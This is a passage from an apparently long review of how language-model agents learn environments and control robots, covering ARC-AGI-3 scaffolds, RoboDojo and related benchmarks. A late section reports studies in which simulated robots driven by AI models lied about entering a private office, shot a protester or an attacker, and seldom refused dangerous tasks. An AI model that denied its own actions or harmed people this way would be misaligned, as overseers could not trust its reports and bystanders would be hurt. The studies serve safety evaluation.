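| Skill | Useful, according to the language model | Likely to succeed, according to the second network | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the dishwasher | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
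| Pick up the knife | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.240 |
| Go to the sink | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.048 |

The language model alone would have chosen to put the knife in the dishwasher. Using the product, the robot picks up the knife instead, which is possible and might even be sensible. At the next step, "put the knife in the dishwasher" again scores close to zero, and an action the owner never asked for, such as dropping the knife in the sink, may score highest simply because it would work. This can happen because the formula only compares skills with one another and has no minimum score that the best one must reach.

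Across 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills 84% of the time and completed 74% of the tasks. Without estimates of whether each skill would succeed, it chose correctly 67% of the time. This kind of grounding helps, but in SayCan it came from outside the language model and covered only the skills on the list. The robot needed separate training for each new skill before it could estimate whether that skill would work.

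SayCan also had no way to report a failed skill to the language model. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) added this feedback by writing into the prompt, after each action, whether it had succeeded, which objects were visible, and any answers from a person. In 120 trials on a real kitchen robot, some of which people deliberately disrupted, this raised success from about 31% to about 60%. In a separate tabletop test, the experimenters made a block too heavy to lift, and after several failures the model proposed finding a lighter one. It had inferred something about the environment that nobody had specified in advance, but only because the scaffold reported each failure in words.

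### Training by trial and error in a text world

GLAM trains the language model itself. In *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023) aimed for what they call functional grounding. A model's words are functionally grounded if the model can use them to predict and control what happens in its environment. This is a weaker requirement than solving Harnad's symbol grounding problem.

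They used BabyAI-Text, the grid world in which Aissi and colleagues later found prompt overfitting, and Flan-T5 with 780 million parameters. At each step:

1. The scaffold writes a prompt containing the goal, the possible actions and a description of what the agent can see.
2. For each of the six possible actions, the program multiplies the model's probabilities for the tokens that spell it, then divides by the total for all six. The agent can therefore never choose an impossible command.
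3. The agent picks an action at random according to these probabilities and receives a reward if it completes the task, with more for finishing quickly.
4. After a batch of such steps, the program adjusts the model's weights to make actions that led to more reward than expected more likely.

Over 1.5 million steps, the agent learned what the commands do in this world, and it did nearly as well when objects had names it hadn't seen in training. It succeeded somewhat less often when the instructions used synonyms for familiar actions, found unfamiliar combinations of tasks harder, and largely failed when the instructions were in French. Carta and colleagues suggest that the learning doesn't transfer when too many grounded words change at once. Copies of the model trained only to imitate successful episodes generalised less well than GLAM, which supports Silver and Sutton's view that agents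 learn things from the consequences of their actions that they don't learn from demonstrations.

Still, GLAM needed 1.5 million steps in a world with six commands, and the designers had supplied the list of commands. A household robot that needed that many steps to learn would break many objects in the process.

### Games without instructions

An agent that can work out rules during a task needs neither a list of skills nor a million practice steps. The most demanding test of this ability is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player isn't told the goal, what the controls do or which object it controls. Each game has several levels, and later ones combine the earlier rules in harder ways. *Schema* (2026), which studies agents that learn an environment by writing programs to describe it, counts 25 public games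 with 183 levels in total. Another 55 "semi-private" games are for ARC Prize's own evaluations of AI models, and 55 more are for a competition.

Finishing isn't enough for a good score. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, compares the number of actions an agent takes on a level, a, with a human baseline, h. The score for a completed level is

S = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

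Suppose the human baseline for a level is 40 actions. An agent that takes 80 actions scores 25%, and one that takes 400 scores 1%. An unfinished level scores nothing, and later levels count for more. A total of 1% could therefore mean that an agent finished almost no levels, or that it finished every level but took ten times as many actions as a person.

The human baseline comes from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize didn't select for puzzle skill. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so it excludes anyone who gave up. An ordinary person therefore wouldn't necessarily score 100%, even though ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that people can solve all the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay logs that the average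 tester scored 48% on the public games.

### From under 1% to 100%

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100%. Faisal (2026) stresses in the news report *ARC Prize 2026* that this score depended on the scaffold. The same model scored 70.3% with the standard scaffold.

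| Model | Released in 2026 | Standard scaffold, % | Adapted scaffold, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2 | 97.7 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3 | 100 |

Zvi Mowshowitz reported in November that Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard scaffold, before the year-end results gave 81.2%. The model's 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results* table, which doesn't label the scaffold. It is almost certainly an adapted score, since the table lists the adapted scores of GPT-6 and Gemini 4 Argon. ARC Prize also publishes single runs, not averages, so small differences between models mean little.

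The standard scaffold, which is the same for every company, gives the model each frame of the game as text and lets it write notes to carry forward. OpenAI's staff examined GPT-5.6 Sol's play under this scaffold and found two problems. The scaffold deleted the model's private reasoning after each action, so at every move the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and short notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also dropped the oldest part, including early experiments that might have shown what a button does.

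OpenAI instead kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next and replaced the dropped text with a summary. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize at first defended its approach, replying that official scores use no provider-specific settings so that comparisons stay fair. By September, ARC Prize was reporting results both with and without such settings.

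### Whether memory or rules were missing

The only information the adapted scaffold adds is the agent's own history. It supplies no list of working actions and no estimate like SayCan's of what will succeed, and by default ARC Prize doesn't let models run code in either condition. The same model gained 37 points on the same games with this history, so many failures that looked like an inability to learn rules were failures to remember what the agent had already learned. This strongly supports the interface explanation, though its proponents usually emphasise missing information about the environment rather than about the agent's own past.

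ARC Prize has a reasonable case for keeping the standard scaffold. The scaffold lets the model write down whatever it will need, and a model that writes poor notes has a real weakness. The foundation says a future general intelligence should manage under these conditions. But the human players could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and a model on the standard scaffold cannot, so the adapted scaffold is fairer for comparing models with people. The choice of scaffold can also reverse the ranking of different companies' models. Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points on one scaffold and loses by 2 on the other.

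GPT-6 Astra's results at different settings complicate OpenAI's account of the cause. ARC Prize ran the model at six levels of reasoning effort, from "none" to "max". With the adapted scaffold, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level. With the standard one, it scored 62.7% at "max", 17.5% at "low" and 35.2% at "none". If "none" means that the model does no private reasoning, the adapted scaffold had no reasoning to keep at that setting, but it still raised the score by more than 60 points. Much of that gain therefore probably came from the better record of moves and observations. The standard scaffold's lower score at "low" than at "none" would make sense if a model that can't reason privately puts more of its thinking into its notes, which that scaffold does keep. ARC Prize doesn't discuss either result, and nobody has published a run with only one of the two changes for this model.

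A better scaffold can't explain the whole rise since March. On the standard scaffold, GPT-6 Astra scored 55 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. Earlier in the summer, Claude Opus 5 had scored nearly four times the previous record without any special scaffold. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the ARC Prize team credited stronger logical reasoning, which let the model explore and plan more independently. These gains fit the training explanation, but the companies haven't disclosed what they trained on, and the 25 public games have been available to practise on since March. The earliest scores are also slightly harder to compare with later ones, because the standard prompt was changed to explicitly invite models to carry information forward. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, which announced a record of 1.5%, links to that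 change.

Some failures persist even when an agent has memory and tools. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of one game without extra software and 97.1% with a scaffold that outside researchers had designed around a few public games. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the scaffold. A builder who tested only one of these games could therefore misjudge whether the agent needed better software or a better model.

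### How the agents work out the rules

In a game with rotating and extending parts, GPT-6 Astra kept notes in its own shorthand. It recorded the length of each part, the direction of the hub, the screen coordinates of each control and the order in which to use the controls. One plan was to extend one part to 3, retract a second to 2 and shorten the first to 1. ARC Prize had seen other models keep notes like these, but not as precisely.

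In another trial, ARC Prize let Astra write and run programs while playing a maze game with guards and moving patrols. Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and one to predict where the patrols would go. Another program compared its predictions with what it observed, a check the café agent never made. This test differed from the one people took, because they had no computer to help them.

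Astra also needed little experience. With the adapted scaffold, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Chollet's team found that a frontier model tends either not to understand a game or to understand it and play about as efficiently as a person. They had expected models to need far more exploration than people even when they eventually succeeded. GPT-5.5's errors on a quarter of the cause-and-effect questions about HalluWorld's grid rules might also have suggested that models would learn much more slowly.

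The scoring favours this style of play. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that the penalty for actions depends on the square of their number, which rewards an agent for analysing the picture and planning at length before acting. Agents and people can both think for as long as they like between moves, but the human testers were paid $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, so few of them probably wanted to spend long on a single move. The paper also argues that perception matters more than planning in these games, because the hard part is seeing objects and shapes in a table of numbers. If so, some of an agent's apparent skill at learning rules is skill at reading the display.

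Smaller models can do well when the scaffold organises the experiments. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, built an agent on the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, compressed to run on a single graphics card without internet access. The agent tests a guess about a game's rules with a short batch of actions, then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files that remain available when its context window fills. An agent that forgets its rejected guesses will use actions to test them again. Frieder's agent scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. Most of this is engineering, which fits the interface explanation, but one version also used weights trained by reinforcement learning, and Frieder concludes that no single component accounts for the result.

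These games resemble the coconut catapult in Bender and Koller's story, a device the octopus had never read about. GPT-6 Astra learned how such devices worked by using them. The octopus couldn't do that, so the result doesn't refute the argument about learning from text alone. It does count against the broader claim that a system built on a language model must fail in situations its training text doesn't cover. The games do contain familiar ideas, such as walls, keys and rotation, in unfamiliar combinations, and the same is mostly true of a kitchen.

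### When the world is noisy and the rules change

ARC-AGI-3 is more predictable than a real environment such as a kitchen. ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic and that their rules and goals are fixed. An action that worked once will therefore work again in the same situation, and a single careful experiment can establish a rule for good. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, welcomed Astra's notes as the kind of explicit world model he had argued for. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called its robustness the key question and predicted many problems in open-ended real-world tasks.

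Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, designed a game around these difficulties. The agent must collect three key fragments on a square grid and then leave by a door, usually within 200 steps. It is given the goal and the names of its actions but not the rules behind them. It sees only the five-by-five area around it, and in each game up to 20% of the cells it sees may be shown incorrectly and up to 10% of its moves may fail. Looking further, revealing hidden cells and interacting with objects use energy. Hazards spread, and conditions such as the weather change every 25 steps. Every 50 steps the game can move the agent somewhere else, and every 100 steps the agent's own abilities change, so it may slip more often.

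Some tiles have an undisclosed rule. If the agent has high energy when it interacts with one, the tile produces a key fragment half the time. If the agent has low energy and a hazard is next to the tile, the tile becomes a hazard. Otherwise the tile becomes empty. The agent therefore learns very little from one failed attempt, because the rule could be useless or the agent could have been unlucky or low on energy. Agents in ARC-AGI-3 never have to distinguish between these explanations.

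The researchers ran five models on 50 random maps of each size.

| Success, % | 6 × 6 | 8 × 8 | 10 × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 48 | 40 | 26 |
| GPT-5 mini | 34 | 22 | 30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 50 | 28 | 38 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 48 | 42 | 32 |
| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 2 | 0 | 0 |

No model won more than half its games, even on the smallest map. The outer cells are always walls, so a 6 × 6 map has only 16 cells to move through, and the agent can see all of them from near the middle. A limited view therefore can't explain many of those failures. The other possible causes are the noise, the changing conditions, the hidden rules and bad luck. By default a map contains only two key fragments, so the agent has to get the third from a rule tile or a hidden cell, and even an agent that knew every rule could still run out of tiles. A score of 50% is hard to judge without knowing how often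 a perfect player would win.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka emphasise that the ranking changes with map size, and conclude that a weaker model can win when its strategy suits the conditions. But with 50 games per entry, a gap of less than about 20 points between two models could easily be chance, and most gaps among the top four are smaller than that. The general decline in success on larger maps is better supported, with the combined rate for those four models falling from 45% on the smallest maps to about 32% on the largest.

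They also credit GPT-5 mini with working out unstated aims, because it finished in the fewest steps and lost few points to hazards. But they averaged steps and points only over the games each model won. Of the top four models, GPT-5 mini won the fewest games on the two smaller sizes, so it may have won only the easier ones.

The agents looked around and revealed hidden cells mainly in the first few steps, then almost stopped exploring and mostly moved. That is efficient if the world stays the same, but here the conditions changed every 25 steps. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka describe agents that committed too early to a guess about the hidden rules and didn't revise it after a change. A kitchen robot with this habit would learn on its first day that the drawers open by voice, and keep giving voice commands after the feature was switched off.

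The scaffold may have encouraged the habit. Each model saw a short history of its actions and a log of notable events, but could reply only with an action, so it couldn't write itself a note such as "the weather changed at step 25, so test the rule tiles again". GPT-6 Astra scored 37 points lower on ARC-AGI-3 without that kind of memory, and the models here are from an older generation that scored close to zero on that test. Running GPT-6.2 Astra on this game with and without its own notes would show whether it can also find rules that are noisy and don't last.

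## Whether general models can perceive and act through a robot

The ARC-AGI-3 games reach the model as text, so an agent never has to guess which cell an object is in. A robot gets pictures, and before it can pick up a knife, it has to estimate from them where the knife is, which way the handle points and how far the arm must move. A model can name the knife correctly and have a sensible plan for it, but still miss it with the gripper.

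### From pictures to joint movements

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, had GPT-6 Astra and two other general models control a simulated robot with two arms. No other trained network stood between the model and the robot. Each turn goes as follows:

1. The scaffold sends three pictures, one from a head camera and one from each wrist, along with the position of each gripper, the joint angles and the number of steps left.
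2. The model replies with a target. It can set any of 14 numbers, seven for each arm: three for position, three for orientation and one for how far the gripper is open.
3. Ordinary software checks whether the arm can reach the target and works out the joint movements. If it can't, the robot stays still and the model gets an error message.
4. After a movement, the next observation includes how far the gripper ended up from its target, for example 20 millimetres.

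The model can make up to 100 calls per attempt, or give up. The record keeps all the text of earlier turns but only the pictures from the last two. There is no command such as "pick up". There is also no depth measurement, so the model has to judge distances from flat pictures.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) produces movements without this written exchange. It leaves no notes that might explain a mistake, and it can fail when the instruction is reworded, but it is fast. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time takes about 83 commands a second. The general models they tested in July 2026 took 2.5 to 5 seconds to give each one. The researchers therefore paused the simulator while the model worked out its answer, whereas an arm fixed to a table can wait for its next command.

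A general model can also write a program to handle the fast control. In a pilot test described in *VICTR* (2026), a paper about improving VLAs, GPT-6 Astra wrote its own control software, which sent the robot's arms 30 targets a second and could stop them for safety. Astra then chose one to three seconds of movement at a time.

In Berman and colleagues' tests, no model got a collapsed humanoid to its feet, whether the model set the joint forces directly, wrote a controller or trained one. Models could guide a robot dog through simple courses when they had a pretrained walking policy to steer. On kitchen tasks adapted from LIBERO, where the models moved the gripper themselves, the best model (Claude Mythos Preview) succeeded 5.5% of the time.

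### General models against specialised policies

Two months later GPT-6 Astra did much better on a harder comparison. Zhang and colleagues used RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tasks, and had Astra attempt each 50 times. It succeeded in 22.5% of attempts, a higher rate than any of the 40 specialised robot policies then on the public leaderboard. The table compares it with the two best of those policies and with GPT-5.5.

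| Success, % | Average | Generalisation | Precision | Long tasks | Memory | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 22.5 | 30.5 | 4.0 | 8.3 | 38.7 | 31.0 |
| DM0.5 | 19.3 | 11.0 | 16.8 | 19.5 | 47.4 | 2.1 |
| GalaxeaVLA | 14.9 | 12.8 | 20.4 | 32.3 | 7.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

Astra's lead comes entirely from the generalisation tasks, which include randomised scenes, and the open-ended tasks, in which the robot must work out what to do from words or a picture. It is far behind on precision and long tasks. The gaps on single tasks are wider still. Astra arranged digits into the largest possible number in 60% of attempts, while no specialised policy managed more than 5%. It built a tower in 2% of attempts, against 79% for the best specialised policy. In one failure, it knocked over the existing blocks while reaching for the next one.

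In a tile game, Astra could pick out the tile that matched its opponent's move, but it never completed the task in 50 attempts. The best specialised policy completed it 90% of the time. The choice between the two kinds of robot would depend on whether the chores are hard to understand or, like putting a plate in a rack, mostly hard to carry out.

Astra's ranking above DM0.5 needs some caution because the lead is only three points and the general models received a written description of each task and its scoring stages. Nobody reran the specialised policies with that text. The comparison between Astra and GPT-5.5 is better controlled because both had the same tools and text. GPT-5.5 almost always failed, so the scaffold can't explain Astra's success, which favours the training explanation.

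Builders can also combine the two kinds of system. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), from the robot company Galbot, reports 48% success on selected RoboDojo tasks when Astra worked with the VLA π0.5. π0.5 alone averages 7% on the full leaderboard, but the selected tasks may have been easier, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from Astra. Over 50 attempts, the combination used 625 million tokens, while Astra controlling the arms by itself used 1.13 billion, or about 23 million per attempt.

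The same idea had worked less well in July, when Berman and colleagues had general models supervise a VLA called MolmoAct. On standard LIBERO tasks, every model made MolmoAct perform worse than it did alone. Mythos Preview lowered performance more than two weaker Claude models did because it overruled the VLA too often. But on three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed alone, Mythos Preview succeeded in a good share of attempts. Earlier models mostly failed on these tasks because they followed the VLA about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. A general model seems most useful as a supervisor in unfamiliar settings that the VLA's training doesn't cover.

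These studies are difficult to compare. *JustRUA* (2026), a controlled study of robot agents based on GPT-6, lists five other systems that each have their own interface and perception software. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) likewise notes that each early report on Astra covers only particular benchmarks or settings. The 48% and 22.5% figures come from different tasks and scaffolds, so they can't be compared directly.

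### Right object, wrong place

A model can be imprecise because it misjudges where an object is or because it doesn't know how to handle it. Berman and colleagues tested the first possibility by adding visual aids. Depth maps and outlines around labelled objects made almost no difference to how well the model controlled a robot arm, but a cursor raised Mythos Preview's success on ten tasks from 6% to 32%. The model could move the cursor, a small red cross, around the gripper camera's picture and ask what object was at that point and how far away it was.

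A depth map already contains the distance to every visible point, but the model evidently needed the distance to one point it had chosen, in a form it could use directly. Similarly, every model tested on the robot dog did better with a compass that gave its heading in degrees, while a crosshair in the centre of its view barely helped. These gains came without any change to the models, as the interface explanation predicts.

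Newer models have less trouble with pictures than older ones. In another test, Berman and colleagues replaced the pictures with detailed written descriptions by Gemini 3.1. Older Claude models did better with the descriptions, but Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse. A text list of the room, like those in *HEAL*, would leave out information that the newer models could have used.

In a test on a real robot dog, the models had to find a table marked with a blue X. Grok 4.1 Fast detected the table's reflection in a glass door and drove the robot at the door until somebody stopped it. Opus 4.6, with the crosshair turned on, misjudged a small bin as being to the left of the mark and out of the way. The bin was directly in front of the dog, which caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres. No model completed a lap of the office corridors. Some misread an image as showing that they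 had already turned into a corridor, and then turned again, which is a hallucination about the agent's own progress.

RoboColiseum is a set of 78 simulated robot tasks. 机器之心's *对决RoboColiseum！GPT、Claude、Gemini机器人能力PK，险胜之后还有黑马* (2026) dates the report on its first contest between general models to 20 October. According to 华尔街见闻, whose article is close to an advertisement for the platform, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 76.28% and GPT-6 Astra 75.99%, effectively a tie. The general models beat specialised policies at following instructions and at spatial understanding. But all four (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon) lost to Paimon, a specialised policy, at general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring. This matches the pattern in RoboDojo.

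The RoboColiseum team also tested the system with parts of the scaffold removed. Without feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, the average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6, and the average time rose from 32 minutes to 58. Removing depth information also lowered success to 80%, though the attempts took less time. The article doesn't give the number of attempts. If there were ten in each condition, the fall from 90% to 80% is a difference of one attempt. The doubling of decisions is harder to attribute to chance, and it makes sense because, without the feedback, the model has to detect a two-centimetre miss from the next picture.

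Without its history, the robot in RoboColiseum kept repeating a failed placement in two of four layouts, but Berman and colleagues found that shortening the history did little harm. When they kept only the first ten turns and the last six or twelve, Opus 4.6 was the only model that did significantly worse at manipulation. The two results are compatible if the agent mainly needs to see its last few attempts, which Berman and colleagues kept and RoboColiseum removed.

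Other failures had little to do with measuring distance. A model in RoboColiseum recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. Once someone told it to hold the handles, it lifted the pot properly with both hands. GPT-6 Astra could pick up a phone but not line it up with the charger. With a five-fingered hand, it failed to stack bowls or take a book from a full shelf, and it didn't lift a single bowl off the table even when given extra information about the shape of the fingers and palm. Since better descriptions helped with the pot but not the bowls, the interface explanation covers only some of these errors.

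### Correcting for a faulty camera

People can adapt to glasses that turn the world upside down. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-6 Astra, without explaining the change to the model, in eight layouts of a task where the robot picks up a named object.

| Change | Successes out of 8 |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Pictures upside down | 8 |
| Pictures mirrored left to right | 6 |
| No head camera | 6 |
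| Right wrist camera only | 3 |
| Every movement displaced at random, by 10 cm on average | 3 |
| Position coordinates reversed | 4 |

When the coordinates are reversed, a command to move forward moves the arm back. In one successful attempt, Astra wrote that it had its forward and backward estimates the wrong way round, then changed its commands. So a general model can sometimes work out mid-task that its actions no longer have their usual effects. The agents in Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's changing grid world rarely managed this, but the rules of that game kept changing, while the robot's coordinates stayed reversed for the whole attempt.

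The table slightly exaggerates the harm because Zhang and colleagues picked eight layouts that Astra had already solved, so the first row had to be eight. Astra might have failed one or two of them in a second normal attempt, so six out of eight may not be a decline. A robot that succeeds after several tries may have persisted rather than adapted. The written notes are better evidence that it adapted, but they come from selected attempts.

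A robot in a kitchen is more likely to get poor camera images than mirrored ones. In RoboColiseum, noise and partly covered lenses lowered every general model's score, and GPT-6.1 Sol's score dropped almost four times as much as Opus 5.5's.

### What practice adds

The humanoid test by Artificial Analysis, with its five practice rounds and saved notes, is the one most like starting a new job. It followed an October preview that used a physical arm. The simulated robot has 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Some tasks mostly require working out an answer, such as finding checkmate in one move or doing a sum on an abacus. Others involve carrying a box to a shelf, watering plants, pouring water through a coffee dripper or fitting a part onto a cart.

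GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, compared with 43 successes for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for GPT-6.2 Sol. With partial credit, their scores were 71.0, 57.5 and 53.7, respectively. In the walking task, every model got the robot to its goal in every attempt without disturbing a package. GPT-6.2 Astra also succeeded in every attempt at the piano, abacus and cart tasks. These three tasks and the walking task accounted for 40 of its successes, and it completed 21 of its 60 attempts at the other six tasks.

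Laundry had the worst results of the ten tasks. No model ended an attempt with even one item in the washing machine, and the results for dishes were little better. One likely reason is that a pile of clothes has a different shape every time, so the saved program that picked up a shirt in practice may not work on the next one. By contrast, a saved program for pressing a piano key still works in a new room because the keys keep their shape and spacing.

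Berman and colleagues measured the effect of practice more directly. They gave models a map of an L-shaped corridor and asked for the robot dog's complete list of commands in advance, with no camera to correct mistakes. The models generally struggled without practice, but all of them improved after a few runs on the same corridor, and Mythos Preview needed only one. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 succeeded once, even after twenty practice runs. Berman and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a particular sequence and hadn't become better planners in general.

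In RoboDojo, Astra did worse when Zhang and colleagues gave it one example of the same task in a different layout. Across 340 matched attempts, it succeeded in 78 without the example, 61 when the example consisted of pictures and gripper positions, and 44 when it was a text description. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Astra already understood the tasks and lacked precision, which an example can't supply, or that it copied positions from the example into a scene where they were wrong. In *VICTR*'s pilot test, demonstrations helped Astra less than they helped π0.5.

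Practice shows a model the consequences of its own movements, while an example shows it movements that worked somewhere else. Silver and Sutton would expect practice to help more. These experiments are only weak evidence for that because they used different robots and models. A direct test would give one copy of a model five practice rounds and another copy five demonstrations of the same chores.

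### The pace since September

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) puts general models and specialised policies on one scale. Playground, which evaluates robot models for developers, defines its ratings so that a lead of D points means the higher-rated system has odds of

10^(D/400)

of outscoring the other on the same benchmark. A 400-point lead therefore means odds of ten to one. GPT-6.2 Astra's rating in November was 2051, about 800 points above π0, the best policy in the index in October 2024. That makes the odds roughly a hundred to one. General models now hold the top two places.

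The leading model's odds of beating π0 doubled about every five months for two years, but since September they have doubled about every five weeks. The faster trend depends heavily on two releases, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which added 281 points in eight days, about three-quarters of the gain since August. A winter without large gains would therefore change the five-week estimate considerably.

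Odds of winning are also a poor measure of how often a policy completes a task, since a policy that succeeds 2% of the time usually outscores one that succeeds 1% of the time. Playground's other measure is easier to interpret: the share of tasks on five benchmarks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time. This share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August and then to 43% by November. Precision tasks, where GPT-6 Astra was so weak in RoboDojo, showed no measurable progress in the year to August, but the leader's odds of winning on them have since risen 21-fold. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score at fitting parts onto a cart is consistent with that improvement.

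General models are further behind on real robots. Playground reports that the best one finishes about one in ten of the hardest tasks in RoboDojo-RC, a test on physical machines, and that each completed task takes 30 minutes and $115 in tokens. Most of that time and money goes to failed attempts. If all attempts take the same time and money, each takes about three minutes and $11.50. Playground projects that within a year, if the pace since September holds, the best system could finish nine in ten of these tasks for about $12 each. A model could reach that cost by failing less often, without becoming faster or cheaper per attempt. At the slower pace of the past two years, the best system would finish about a quarter of the tasks.

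It is unclear how general the leading models still are. *JustRUA* describes this line of work as using general models that receive no robot training, while Zhang and colleagues say only that nobody fine-tuned the models for their evaluation. Playground suspects that the laboratories have started to train them for robots. Across 21 language models, coding skill predicts the robot rating well, as expected, since these models mostly control robots by writing code. But GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points above what its coding scores predict, and Fable 5.2 rates 190 points above, while Gemini 4 Carbon and Kimi K3.1 Pro are close to the prediction. General intelligence scores don't explain the difference either. If Playground is right, the newest results are evidence that training on action helps, and weaker evidence that skill with text and images transfers to controlling a robot without such training.

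### Good conduct in text, bad conduct in the simulator

In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) cite Astra's win on RoboDojo, and a second study, Astranomy, in which it also beat the best VLAs, as signs that general models may soon control real machines. Such models could do harm through a robot, but developers mostly check their conduct by asking them questions. Bhamidipaty and colleagues, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, therefore tested whether the answers predict what a model does with a robot.

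One study tested the five latest generally available Claude models on the same six everyday situations in two ways. The model either read about the situation as a hypothetical or controlled a simulated robot in it. The models were nearly always helpful, honest and harmless in the text version, but when controlling the robot they often failed to understand their surroundings and behaved much worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In 62 of 100 simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office although it knew or suspected that it had.

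The knife incident was probably a failure of perception more than of values. A written question about a toddler and a knife names both, so the model doesn't have to recognise them. In the simulator, it has to recognise what it is carrying and who is waiting for it. A model can have a good rule about knives and small children but not apply it because it hasn't recognised that the rule is relevant to the scene. Better cameras, or a cursor like the one Berman and colleagues tried, might reduce this kind of harm without any change to the model's values.

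A more accurate sense of position wouldn't help with the office, because it would make Fable 5.1 surer of where it was but no more honest about it. A robot that entered the office without realizing it would have made a spatial error, like those in the corridors, where models lost track of which turning they had taken. But Bhamidipaty and colleagues counted cases in which the model at least suspected where it was and denied it.

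However, "knew or suspected" covers a wide range. A flat denial is a lie if the model is certain it went in, but closer to the guessing that Kalai and colleagues describe if the model only thinks it may have. In the second case, the honest reply is "I may have". Someone who recorded only whether the robot's statement was true would count lies, guesses and innocent mistakes alike as hallucinations about its own history. Telling them apart requires evidence of what the model believed, such as its written reasoning.

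Bhamidipaty and colleagues caution that they designed the situations to bring out failures, so the rates don't show how often a household robot would do such things. A hundred runs give a fairly precise rate for one situation (chance would seldom move Haiku's count of 30 below 20 or above 40), but six situations are a tiny sample of what happens in a home. Their main conclusion, that tests in text alone can greatly overestimate how safe a model will be in a robot, still holds because they compared the two versions on the same situations.

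Misunderstanding doesn't explain every case of harm. In *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026), models controlled a simulated armed robot that had to deliver a package. When a protester blocked the warehouse entrance, GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and went on with the delivery. When a man was beating a worker, Gemini 4 Neon shot the attacker in 20 of 30 runs. These were probably not failures to recognise a person. Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anybody, so controlling a robot through a camera doesn't by itself make a model behave this way.

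Models also seldom refuse when a person asks them to do something dangerous with a robot. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a September test in which GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and the robot model MolmoAct2 controlled real robot arms. The testers recorded 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials of five hazardous tasks, and 20 of those came from one model on one task. If they divided the trials evenly, that model refused that task every time, and there were only two refusals in the other 280 trials.

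A model that reads the scene correctly and has no harmful goal can still be dangerous if it controls the robot's movements poorly. Zhang and colleagues stopped testing GPT-6 Astra on physical robots because it repeatedly ordered unreasonable or unsafe movements, some of which damaged the equipment. Nobody was hurt. From the trials they kept, they judged that Astra was better at interpreting the tasks than at carrying them out safely.

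## Whether agents become more consistent as they become more able

Newer models keep raising the average success rate on tests of agents. It is less clear whether they also become more consistent, so that a robot that pours coffee properly one day will do so again the next.

### Once in four tries, or all four

Researchers summarise repeated attempts at a task in two ways. The first, pass@k, is the probability that an agent succeeds at least once in k tries. The second, pass^k, is the probability that it succeeds in all k. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, then

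pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

With a 90% success rate, pass@4 is 99.99% and pass^4 is about 66%.

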